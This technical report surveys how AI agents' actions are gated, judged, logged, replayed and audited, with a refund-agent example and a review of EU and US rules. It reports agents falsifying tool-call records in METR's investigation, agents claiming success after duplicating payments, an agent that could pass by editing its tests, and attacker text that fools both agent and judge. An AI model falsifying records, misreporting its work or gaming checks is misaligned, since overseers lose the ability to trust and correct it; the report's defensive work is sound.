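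Runtime assurance means monitoring an unverified controller and intervening when necessary. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers its use to keep aircraft systems with complex functions within safe limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined backup manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling it up, to prevent it from flying into the ground.

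Verifying the baseline controller in advance can be difficult. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled a group of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* explains how a system with an unverified backup can be safe by continually computing safe trajectories, so it can return to the latest one at any time.

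Another design, called shielding, leaves the advanced controller in charge but removes or replaces its unsafe actions one at a time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) includes both shielding and switching in its plan for using Simplex with learned components. The refund gate resembles a shield that removes actions. One that replaces actions might turn a request for $5,000 into a payment of $100, a permitted amount that neither the model nor the customer proposed.

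Switching too readily is also a problem, because the baseline controller usually performs worse than the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant in which the baseline controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switches. For the refund agent, the equivalent of the baseline controller is escalation to staff, which is a safe fallback only while there are enough staff to handle the cases.

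### What a deterministic gate depends on

Kaptein and colleagues require every rule to be a deterministic function, which they write as

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule. If it could return different results for the same inputs, the paper argues, the same run might be blocked on Monday and permitted on Tuesday, and an auditor could not check a past decision by recomputing it.

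Rules differ in how much of this information they use:

| What the rule reads | A rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The agent and the type of action | This agent may issue refunds |
| The action's arguments | No refund exceeds $100 |
| Earlier steps in the run | The agent must look up the order before it refunds anything |
| The record shared by all agents | All agents together refund at most $1,000 a day |

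Ordinary access control uses only the first row. An agent with permission to read a database and send email can email confidential data to an outsider, because access control permits each step regardless of what came before it.

Kaptein and colleagues give an example of a rule that blocks agents outside their permitted working hours. They say that the rule depends only on the agent, but it also depends on the time, because the same agent gets a different result at 3 a.m. than at noon. The rule is deterministic only if the time is an input, and an auditor can recompute its decision only if someone recorded the time.

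Their use of probabilities creates another difficulty. They combine the results of separate rules as if the rules were independent, so ten rules that each give a 10% chance of a violation produce a combined score of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A gate that blocks any action scoring above 0.5 would refuse this one, although its score under each individual rule is well below that threshold. The individual scores are also uncertain. According to the paper, the scores in its own implementation indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet compared them with actual rates of violation.

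*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that doesn't use probabilities. The design comes from a company that sells such gates. The gate permits, defers or denies an action based only on the action, the policy and the state of the system. Before the decision, the software converts each proposal to a standard form. For example, a call to "deploy" a payments service to "prod" and a call to "release" it to "production" become the same action, so the difference in wording can't change the decision.

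This conversion must recognise different names for the same action and keep different actions separate. If the software misses a synonym, a rule written for the usual name may fail to block a forbidden action. If it treats different actions as the same, such as refunds of 60 dollars and 60 pounds, the system may carry out one when the gate approved the other.

In Fatmi's tests on a single computer, half of all decisions took less than 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. A language model takes much longer to generate a tool call. It is less clear whether the gate is always consulted. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that did not go ahead without authorization, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation, which means about 7 attempts in 10,000 went ahead without it. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests, but reports separately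 that no attempt to bypass the gate succeeded. Under that definition, the two results contradict each other unless the tests measured different things.

### Using a model as the judge

Fixed rules can't check everything that matters. A few lines of code can compare $60 with $100, but they can't determine whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle or whether an email to a customer sounds threatening. A second language model can assess both. It can also apply a written policy without anyone having to turn it into code.

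*NOMOS* compared using a model as the judge with using a gate. The agent's success at its tasks did not differ significantly between the gate and a strong model as the judge, but the judge needed 347 model calls during operation and the gate needed none. With a locally run model as the judge, the agent completed 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the gate (confidence interval for the difference, 6 to 26 percentage points). The judge's lower success rate is a substantial disadvantage for a company that has to run the model itself because it can't send customer data to an outside provider.

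The main objection to using a judge is that text can influence it. An attacker's message that gets the agent to request a forbidden refund may also get the judge to approve it. Judges can also reward the wrong qualities. In Atkinson's experiment, an automated judge rated fluent recommendations above a correct decision to do nothing, so it failed to detect that GPT-4o was intervening too often.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each approve 5% of harmful actions, and their errors are independent, a majority approves about 0.7%. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure remains 5%. In an example from He and Yu, who propose asking several models to certify important actions, three monitoring agents built on the same family of models all misread a brief network delay as a hardware failure.

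A judge is harder to predict than the refund gate, and this matters more than whether its verdicts vary for identical inputs. A person can read the gate's rules and work out what it will do with any amount, but nobody can do this for the judge. An operator could meet Kaptein and colleagues' requirement of identical outputs for identical inputs by running the judge on a server with batch-invariant kernels. But the experiments on rewording suggest that the judge might still permit a refund when the customer describes the kettle as "cracked" and refuse it when he writes "split".

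The judge and the gate can work together. Kaptein and colleagues suggest treating the judge's verdict as a step in the agent's path, so that a fixed rule can use it. For example, the gate might permit a refund only if the judge accepts the photograph and the amount is within the limit. An attacker who fools the judge can then obtain at most a refund that the other rules allow. This guarantee holds only if the judge cannot override the gate.

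### Checking the result of several steps

A gate on every tool call can be unnecessarily strict when the intermediate steps have no lasting effect. A programming agent may edit a file 20 times before the program works, and nobody needs to approve the first 19 versions. Mandl and colleagues propose an arrangement called a Deterministic Envelope, which they write as

s⁻ → B → G → s⁺

The agent starts from an accepted state s⁻, such as the current version of a program. It can work in any way within the variation space B, but its results there are drafts. A draft becomes the next accepted state, s⁺, only if it passes the exit check G. The check covers just the properties that later steps use.

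In the paper's example, an agent has to make a payment program reject invalid international bank account numbers. The team sets seven conditions beforehand, including that the new code must pass the tests, use only approved libraries and change files only in the payments folder. In the first run, the agent's solution meets all seven conditions, and the system accepts it. In the second, the solution works but uses an unapproved library, so the system rejects it. In the third, the agent organises the code differently from the first run but meets every condition, so the two results are equivalent for the purposes of the process.

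The agent must not be able to change the conditions. If it could edit the tests, it could make any program pass. The team therefore restricts access to the tests, and one of the seven conditions is that they are unchanged.

The exit check can't make two accepted results agree on a property it doesn't examine. In the example, if nobody has specified whether the program should accept account numbers typed in lower case, one run might produce a program that accepts them and another a program that doesn't, and both would pass.

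Mandl and colleagues place a check wherever a difference between runs could start to have a real effect. If work is easy to check and easy to undo, the agent can work freely for a long stretch before an automatic check. For an action that is irreversible and hard to check, they recommend human approval or not using a model at all. The final check would come too late to stop a payment made partway through the stretch, so the payment needs its own check beforehand.

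Some products already work in one of these two ways. According to the paper's survey of vendors' documentation, Claude Code can check individual actions using rules, a person or a classifier model, while GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in a separate copy of the code and can't approve its own changes. The paper does not test whether envelopes make processes more stable or offer a general method for deciding which properties the check should cover.

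### Permitted actions can still cause harm

The rules may be wrong. The refund gate pays up to $100 to any customer with a large enough order whose complaint the model accepts, even if the kettle works. When a model translates a written policy into rules, as in *NOMOS*, any error in the translation affects every call in the same way until someone notices it.

A permitted command can also have an effect that the rule's author did not foresee. In an example from He and Yu, an agent deletes unused test machines to save money, as its rules allow, but one of them contained an undocumented backup for an important service. Similarly, a gate that treats "run this script" as one action can't check what the script does. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in an environment that passes each of the code's system calls through the gate.

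Harm can build up from steps that are individually acceptable. Fifty refunds of $100 each pass the refund gate, and together they cost $5,000. To limit the total, the gate needs a memory of earlier refunds, and its developer can add a rule such as this before the line that permits a refund:

```
if state.refunded_today + action.amount > 1000:
    return DENY
```

The gate is still a deterministic function of the action, the policy and the state, because the running total is part of the state. But customers may find the system less consistent than before. If ten people have already received $100 today, the gate blocks the eleventh person's payment, even though her claim for a broken kettle is as valid as theirs and would have been paid yesterday.

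When several agents spend the same money, they need a shared budget, not just a separate memory for each agent. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a company with fifty purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. When the same event prompts all the agents to buy, gates that check each order separately let the total reach $600,000. A shared budget keeps it within $250,000.

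The memory must also be accurate at the moment of payment. The refund gate would prevent the double $60 payment described earlier only if `order.refunded` came from the payment service's own records. If the agent's software updates that figure only when it receives a confirmation, a late confirmation leaves it at zero and the gate permits the refund again.

Two agents acting at once can exceed a limit even if every record is correct. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. The gate checks both requests before either transfer is complete, reads a total of 9 each time and permits both. The team has now spent 11 credits, although each decision was correct for the total the gate read.

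One solution is to lock the whole system from each check until the action is complete. This is safe, but agents working on unrelated tasks have to wait for one another. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, instead identifies which records each rule depends on and protects only those. In a scripted purchasing test without a language model, it prevented violations that occurred with two existing gate products.

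Human approval leaves more time for the state to change. Suppose the refund agents have paid out $900 of their $1,000 limit when one of them asks a manager to approve a $100 refund. While the manager is deciding, other agents pay out the remaining $100. The gate could check the total again after the approval, but it would then refuse a refund that the manager had just approved. Or it could reserve the $100 when the agent makes the request. The approval would then remain valid, but other customers could not receive that money while the manager was deciding, even if the manager then rejected the refund.

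## What makes an executed action traceable?

An action is traceable if someone can later establish from records what the system did, why the system permitted it and what effect it had. The refund agent's log might reduce a whole refund to one line, such as "refund $60: success". That line merges five events:

1. The model proposed a refund by generating some text.
2. The software parsed the text into a tool call with an order number and an amount.
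3. The gate permitted the call.
4. The payment service received the request.
5. The customer's account gained $60.

Each event can happen without the next. The parser may fail to read the model's text, the gate may permit a request that never reaches the payment service, or the service may receive a request and reject it.

A later event can also happen more often than an earlier one. This is how the customer with the cracked kettle came to receive $120:

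| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:04:00 | The model proposes a $60 refund, the software parses it and the gate permits it |
| 10:04:01 | The payment service receives the request |
| 10:04:02 | The service pays $60, but its confirmation gets lost |
| 10:04:31 | The agent's software stops waiting and sends the request again |
| 10:04:32 | The service pays another $60 and confirms it |
| 10:04:33 | The software logs "refund $60: success" |

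The service received two requests and made two payments, although there was only one proposal, one parsed call and one permission. The log therefore misreports the effect, even though it records the decision correctly.

### Preventing a second payment

The software treated the timeout as a failure, but a timeout only means that no answer arrived in time. The request or the confirmation may have been lost, or the service may still be processing the request.

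In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how nine recent models handle this uncertainty. The agents worked with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks, and Li compared their actions with a ledger of every effect. The refund tool in this test ignores repeated requests, so the double payments were customer charges rather than refunds, but the mechanism is the same.

The strongest models, which had instructions to do everything exactly once, usually checked whether a request had worked before resending it. When only the confirmation was missing, they caused a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the first request was still in progress, their check found nothing, and they caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of episodes.

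Li proves that checking can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a payment request has disappeared for good. To finish the task, the agent must send it again at some point, say after ten minutes. If the request is instead only delayed and will take effect after eleven minutes, the agent observes exactly the same things for the first ten minutes. It therefore sends the request again, and the payment happens twice. Waiting longer helps only if someone knows the maximum delay.

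An idempotency key is a unique label that the software attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. The service acts on each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the software can retry without knowing whether the first request went through. When Li let every service accept keys, agents used them in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every episode that still had a duplicate, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

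Relying on the model to reuse the right key is risky. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. Ordinary code can attach the key instead. In Li's test, 99% of the episodes that used this method had every required effect exactly once.

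The code also has to use the same key for every retry of a decision and a different key for each separate decision. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the current time period. If the software recomputed the key for a retry in the next period, it would get a different key and could pay twice. If a customer were owed two separate $30 refunds for identical broken mugs, both requests might get the same key and the service would pay only one. Generating a key once for each decision and storing it avoids both errors.

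Li's agents reported completing the task in 90% of the episodes in which they duplicated an effect. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of what happened outside the agent.

### What a trace needs to contain

A trace is the ordered record of one run. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that it cover the whole run and not only the final answer. Their list includes the text given to the model, its output, the parsed action, the tool call and result, any retries and the gate's decision. For the kettle refund, a useful trace would answer these questions:

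| Question | What the trace must hold | Entry for the kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Identity of the agent, the customer and any approver; the model's version | Refund agent, model version 4.2, for the logged-in customer; no approver |
| On what information? | The full text the model received, including earlier tool results | The complaint, the refund policy and an order record showing $60 |
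| What did it propose? | The model's raw output and the parsed call with all its arguments | Refund $60 on order 20418833 |
| Under which rule? | The gate's result, the version of its rules and the facts it used | Permitted under version 7; $0 refunded so far |
| With what effect? | Every request sent, with its key, and every response or timeout | Two requests with one key; one timeout; one payment of $60 |

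Recording both the raw output and the parsed call helps to locate errors. If the payment service received a request for $6,000, an investigator can compare the two to see whether the model wrote "6000" or the parser dropped the decimal point from "60.00".

Audit records can easily omit an action's arguments, the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft's seven minimum fields for audit records include the requested action but not its arguments. A log with only those fields could not distinguish a $60 refund from a $6,000 one.

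Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that a trace can also contain enough to repeat a decision but too little to judge it. In one of his examples, a model gives a transaction a fraud score of 0.72, and a rule allows it because the score is below 0.75. The transaction later turns out to be fraudulent. An auditor who has the model, its inputs and the rule can reproduce the decision exactly. To judge whether the decision was reasonable, the auditor also needs to know why the company considered 0.75 a suitable threshold for that kind of transaction.

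Approvals need as much care as payments. Zhao constructs an example in which a company says that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Under the company's policy, someone must approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent emails a document to an outsider. The agent logs what it sent, a separate authorization server logs what people approved, and the mail gateway logs what left the company. The records for three emails lead to different conclusions:

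- **Compliant.** The server recorded an approval at 10:02:11. Four seconds later, the gateway recorded delivery of the same file to the same recipient.
- **Violation.** The agent's log shows that a user confirmed the email in the chat window, but the server has no approval for it. This conclusion holds only if the server's log is complete.
- **Undecidable.** The agent's log names no approval, and the company has lost the server's log for that hour.

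One violation disproves a claim that every email complied with a policy, even if other records are missing. To confirm the claim, an auditor would need complete records for every email it covers. No record could show whether an approver understood a document's contents.

### What hash chains and signatures prove

A trace is weak evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. A hash chain makes alterations visible by storing the hash of each entry in the next one. This example uses shortened, invented hashes:

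| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate permits a $60 refund | none | a41f |
| 2 | Software sends the payment request | a41f | 77c0 |
| 3 | Payment service confirms | 77c0 | e91b |

If someone changes $60 to $600 in the first entry, its hash changes too, perhaps to 3d52. The second entry still contains the old hash, a41f, so the mismatch reveals the edit.

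Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash to hide the change. Editing the last entry is even easier, because no later entry contains its hash. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which credits the basic method to Schneier and Kelsey (1998), notes that the last entry often records whether a run passed or failed. The usual remedy is to give the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals, which *aiAuthZ* (2026) includes as an option. Anyone who received e91b can detect a later change to any of the three entries.

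A digital signature adds evidence of who issued a record. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a signature on each record and a chain linking all the records, because signatures alone would not show that someone had removed a record.

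If the company that runs the agent also holds the signing key, it can rewrite a record and sign it again. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log that a company keeps for itself may reveal tampering, but people still have to trust the company. Depositing a hash elsewhere reduces the need for that trust.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to delete old records, such as privacy, but deleting whole entries breaks the chain. The *Five-Plane* design requires a company either to keep the hashes needed to check the remaining records or to accept a date before which nobody can verify the log. *aiAuthZ* keeps the chain intact by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries and leaving the rows in place.

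These protections seem rare in practice. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed offered records that would reveal tampering.

A hash chain protects a false record as well as a true one. If the software pays $120 but writes "refund $60: success", the chain proves only that nobody has changed the line since. A hash chain would also have preserved the empty tool results in Khatchadourian's logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* cautions that a matching hash does not prove who wrote a record, whether anyone authorized the action or whether the content is true.

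The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that combines hash chains with outside storage of the hashes, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event will reach it.

To check whether the agent's log is complete, an auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write. For refunds, this could be the payment service's ledger. Zhao recommends comparing the two records in both directions. A payment in the ledger with no entry in the agent's log means the log omitted it, and a logged success with no payment in the ledger means the log entry is false. In the cracked-kettle case, the ledger would show two payments where the log shows one. But if the agent could also send money through another service, neither record would show those payments.

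### Replaying a recorded run

Engineers can use a detailed trace to step through a past run without calling the model or paying anyone. This is recorded replay:

1. During the original run, the software saves the input and output of every model call and tool call.
2. Later, an engineer starts the agent's ordinary code again with the same initial input.
3. When the code calls the model, the replay software returns the saved output.
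4. When the code calls a tool, the replay software returns the saved result.
5. The parser, the gate and the rest of the code run as usual, and the engineer can examine what they do.

In a rerun, by contrast, the agent calls the model and the tools again. If an engineer reran the kettle case, the model might escalate it this time, or the agent might pay the customer again if it still had access to the live payment service. A recorded replay always produces the same refund request because it uses the model's recorded answer, so a match between a run and its replay is not evidence that the model would repeat its choice.

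The replay is exact only if the trace includes everything that could vary, such as the time if the code reads the clock.

Engineers can also use recorded replay to test a fix. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records each point at which an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses where to go next. In cut-point replay, an engineer runs new code at some of these points and uses the record for the others.

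In one of the six test incidents, an agent used the order number as the refund amount, for example requesting $5,000 for order 5000. The engineer adds a cap to the refund tool and starts a cut-point replay, which takes the model's faulty request from the record and runs the new version of the tool on it. The test passes if the cap blocks the refund. If the replay also took the tool's result from the record, the new code would never run, and the test would show the $5,000 refund whether or not the repair worked.

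For all six incidents, Chawla and Koul's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and a harmless edit. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing one comparison with another. The tests detected 51 of these changes, 110 made no difference to the recorded cases, and 31 affected only details that the tests deliberately ignored. None of the undetected changes allowed the recorded unsafe action. A test that took every result from the record detected none of the 192.

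Recording took 23 microseconds per call, compared with an assumed 300 milliseconds for the model to respond. Full replays of the incidents were identical in 20 repetitions, but simulated models had produced the original runs, so the study did not test recordings of a real model.

The simulated models may also make cut-point tests look cheaper and more consistent than they would be with real models. In Chawla and Koul's tests, the second of the two model calls in each incident ran live, although they say that a team can run such tests after every code change without any model calls. With a real model, this live call would cost money and its result could vary between tests. The engineer can't always replace it with the model's recorded reply, because that reply may no longer fit if the repaired tool returns something new.

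Changed code may also make a call that nobody recorded. Suppose the original agent looked up the order once and the new version looks it up twice. The record has no result for the second lookup. *Chronicle* numbers the calls of each kind, so it detects that the second lookup is missing from the record and stops with an error. It also reports a problem if the new code makes fewer calls than the old. The engineer can then record a new run or let the extra lookup run live.

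Counting calls doesn't catch every mismatch. *Chronicle* doesn't detect when the code makes the same calls in a different sequence. Counting alone would also miss a lookup of a different customer's order, and the replay would then return the first customer's data. *Chronicle* can't yet reproduce a recorded error at a point where it replays from the record. If the agent's software reports timeouts as errors, as many programs do, an engineer couldn't use *Chronicle* to replay the timeout that caused the double refund. Any tool that runs live during a replay needs a test environment, or the replay may make a real payment.

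### Resuming without repeating completed steps

In checkpointed execution, the software saves the result of each step when the step finishes. If a crash stops the run partway through, the software restores the saved results and continues from the first step that doesn't have one.

Chawla and Koul mention two products that work similarly. Temporal resumes long-running workflows after a failure, and LangGraph saves an agent's state so that the agent can restart from an earlier step. A resumed workflow doesn't repeat the model calls it has already completed. If the refund agent crashes after the model has chosen a refund, it resumes with that choice. If it called the model again, the model might escalate the case instead.

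Even with checkpointing, a payment looks unfinished if the agent crashes after the service has paid the customer but before the software has stored the result. The resumed agent then sends the request again. The software therefore has to store the idempotency key before it sends the first request, so that it can use the same key after a crash.

Restoring an earlier state doesn't reverse what happened outside the agent. Li describes AgentRewind, a system that can return an agent's context and files to an earlier point. It treats calls to outside services as irreversible and takes their results from its log.

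### What investigators could reconstruct

Investigators rarely start with an ideal trace. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by an ordinary installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can send emails, run commands and manage a calendar. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk before and after each action, and compared the copies to see which files had changed.

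The most useful files were OpenClaw's session transcripts, which record each tool call's name, arguments and identifier. The result carries the same identifier, so an investigator can match it to the call. A separate runtime log records when tools start and finish. If a call appears in this log but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes runtime logs after 24 hours, after which an investigator can no longer make this comparison.

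Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions while holding constant everything they could control. Some traces recurred every time, including configuration files, stored credentials and the folder layout, all of which ordinary code produces. The model's reasoning, its sequence of tools and the notes it wrote to its own memory varied between runs.

When asked for a reminder, for example, the assistant sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file of periodic tasks. An investigator who knew only the first pattern could look for a scheduled job, find none and wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder. The researchers attribute this difference to the context the model received, which can change as the assistant's memory files change. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the model's behavior would vary when given identical text.

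OpenClaw doesn't store that text. It assembles the model's input from the conversation, memory files and settings, any of which may have changed before someone investigates. If the agent read or edited a file, the transcript records the contents, but it doesn't record changes the user made directly.

The reasons for an action are harder still to recover. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model's provider returns, but providers of leading models now return summaries and encrypted data instead of the full text. An investigator may be able to prove that the agent deleted a file without knowing whether it misread the request, followed an old note in its memory or obeyed an instruction on a web page. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, informative. They also cite evidence that models often don't mention what influenced their answers, so even the full text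 might not show why the agent acted.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had much better access when it investigated a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts from individual agents, including their full reasoning, and a copy of a software cache through which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

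The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

METR also used the two sources to test how complete the transcripts were. It picked 100 messages at random from the cache and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they covered only a little over 90% of the activity.

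More than 7% of the transcripts also contained tool-call records that the agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that it had missed others. The transcripts were so long that METR used AI agents for much of the reading, and the investigators did not notice some of these agents' mistakes for some time. In one case, an agent drafting a chart missed a large amount of the data.

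## Do laws and auditors require reproducible outputs or records?

The EU AI Act and US bank supervisors call for records, documentation and steady performance, but neither requires a system to return the same output when rerun. An auditor may therefore be unable to repeat an old decision even though the company has broken no rule. EU medical device law comes closer to requiring identical outputs, because it names repeatability as a design goal.

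### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems built into regulated products and systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A shop's refund agent is in neither group, so the duties below would not apply to it.

These rules do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The start date for systems built into products is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

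The Act does not use the three levels of model, decision and action, so the last column of this table is an interpretation:

| Article | What it requires of a high-risk system | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs of events throughout the system's life | Action |
| 19 and 26 | The provider and the organisation using the system keep the logs they control for at least six months | Action |
| 13 | Users can interpret the outputs, and the instructions explain how to collect and read the logs | Decision |
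| 14 | A person can oversee the system, override its output and stop it | Decision and action |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintained over the system's life | Model or decision, across many cases |

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires logging that helps identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale, and monitor it in use. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. For most systems, the article does not list what to record.

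For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This minimum log leaves out the model's version, settings and scores, so nobody could repeat a search from it alone. It also leaves out inputs that led to no match, such as a picture of a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise.

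Engineers often read more into the article than it says. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* connects the article to practices such as versioning data sets and giving each training run a unique identifier, so that a developer can reconstruct how a model was built. These practices would help reproduce a model, but the article does not mention them.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions falls short when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a log might show that a reviewer clicked "approve" but not whether she had opened the file. The wording of Article 12 doesn't settle how much of this detail a company must record.

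Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. Even if it were published, companies that followed it would be presumed to comply with the Act only if it were also adopted as a harmonised European standard and the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

### What "consistently" means in Article 15

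The Act comes closest to requiring repeatable outputs with the word "consistently" in the European Commission's *Article 15*. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Because "those respects" are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the article doesn't require a system to give identical answers.

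As with the reworded questions, a system's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change. If a system that accepts or rejects loan applications wrongly decides 50 of 1,000 cases in one run and a different 50 in the next, 100 people get a different decision, although its accuracy is 95% both times. A fully deterministic system could also fail the requirement. If a change in the economy lowers its accuracy from 95% to 80%, it is no longer performing consistently, even though it would still make the same decision on the same application.

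Article 15 also requires systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This means that a system must cope with such problems, not that they can never occur, so a system could meet this requirement even if it sometimes reached different decisions about the same applicant. The article does not set a maximum rate of changed decisions. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74* explains. A provider could also report how often decisions repeat, as Khatchadourian did for financial agents, but the article does not require this.

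### Banks and medical devices

US bank supervisors were publishing guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from wrong or misused models, long before language models existed. The best-known guidance is SR 11-7, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers and software vendors still cite it, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both SR 11-7 and a separate statement on models that banks use against money laundering on 17 April 2026.

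The 2011 guidance called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. Banks were to log every change to a model's code, record cases in which staff overrode the model, and compare its forecasts with what later happened. They were also to check that small changes in the inputs did not produce unexpectedly large changes in the output, which tests stability rather than repeatability. An outsider with these records might well have been able to repeat a calculation, but the guidance did not set that as the standard.

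The 2026 version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is shorter and weaker than the 2011 version. Its two-sentence documentation section describes adequate documentation as helpful. Its inventory covers models "under development or in use", whereas the 2011 inventory also included recently retired ones. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

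The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving. Its definition of a model also excludes deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank built an agent from a language model and a rule-based gate that enforces fixed spending limits, the guidance would cover neither.

The bank must still choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI. In April the agencies planned to request public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The older guidance may not have covered such an agent either, because it applied only to models with quantitative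 outputs, such as a fraud score, and a written verdict such as "dismiss" might not count as one.

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation addresses reproducibility more directly. It requires developers to design software, whether it is part of a device or a device by itself, for "repeatability", reliability and performance in line with its intended use. If a program measures a tumour as 11 millimetres across and then as 14 millimetres on the same scan, its developer would struggle to meet this requirement, even if the average of many measurements is accurate.

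The regulation does not specify how closely the results must match. A tolerance of half a millimetre might be harmless when doctors measure a large tumour but too wide when they are deciding whether a small one has grown. The developer therefore has to choose a matching rule and justify it for the intended use. Bit-for-bit equality would satisfy any such rule, but the regulation doesn't require it.

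### Three questions an auditor can ask

An auditor who asks for a "reproducible" decision may want the answer to any of three questions.

**Can someone compute the result again?** This question applies at the model level. To check, someone needs the model, the exact input and the conditions described earlier, such as the same software and number format.

To reconstruct a past decision, an auditor needs to know what information the system had, what it decided, which rule it applied, and what happened next. A trace provides this without anyone having to run the model.

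Solozobov adopts the term "procedural regularity" from Kroll and colleagues (2017) and describes it as making decisions under an announced set of rules and applying them consistently. Even a complete record of one decision cannot show this, because checking whether the same rules applied to everyone requires comparing that case with others.

A process can have procedural regularity and still give people different results. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US lottery for immigrant visas, in which people with identical applications can get different outcomes. The lottery applies one rule to all of them, provided that nobody can choose the random numbers after seeing who entered. A process can also have procedural regularity when its rule is bad, as it would if a bank automatically rejected every applicant born on a Tuesday.

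An auditor could repeat every score from a conventional machine-learning model exactly and still be unable to state the rule the model follows. Solozobov separates a decision's logic from its boundary, the line between cases that go one way and cases that go the other. When the model's weights are fixed, the logic is available because anyone with the saved weights and the processing steps can calculate the same score again, but explanation tools only approximate the boundary.

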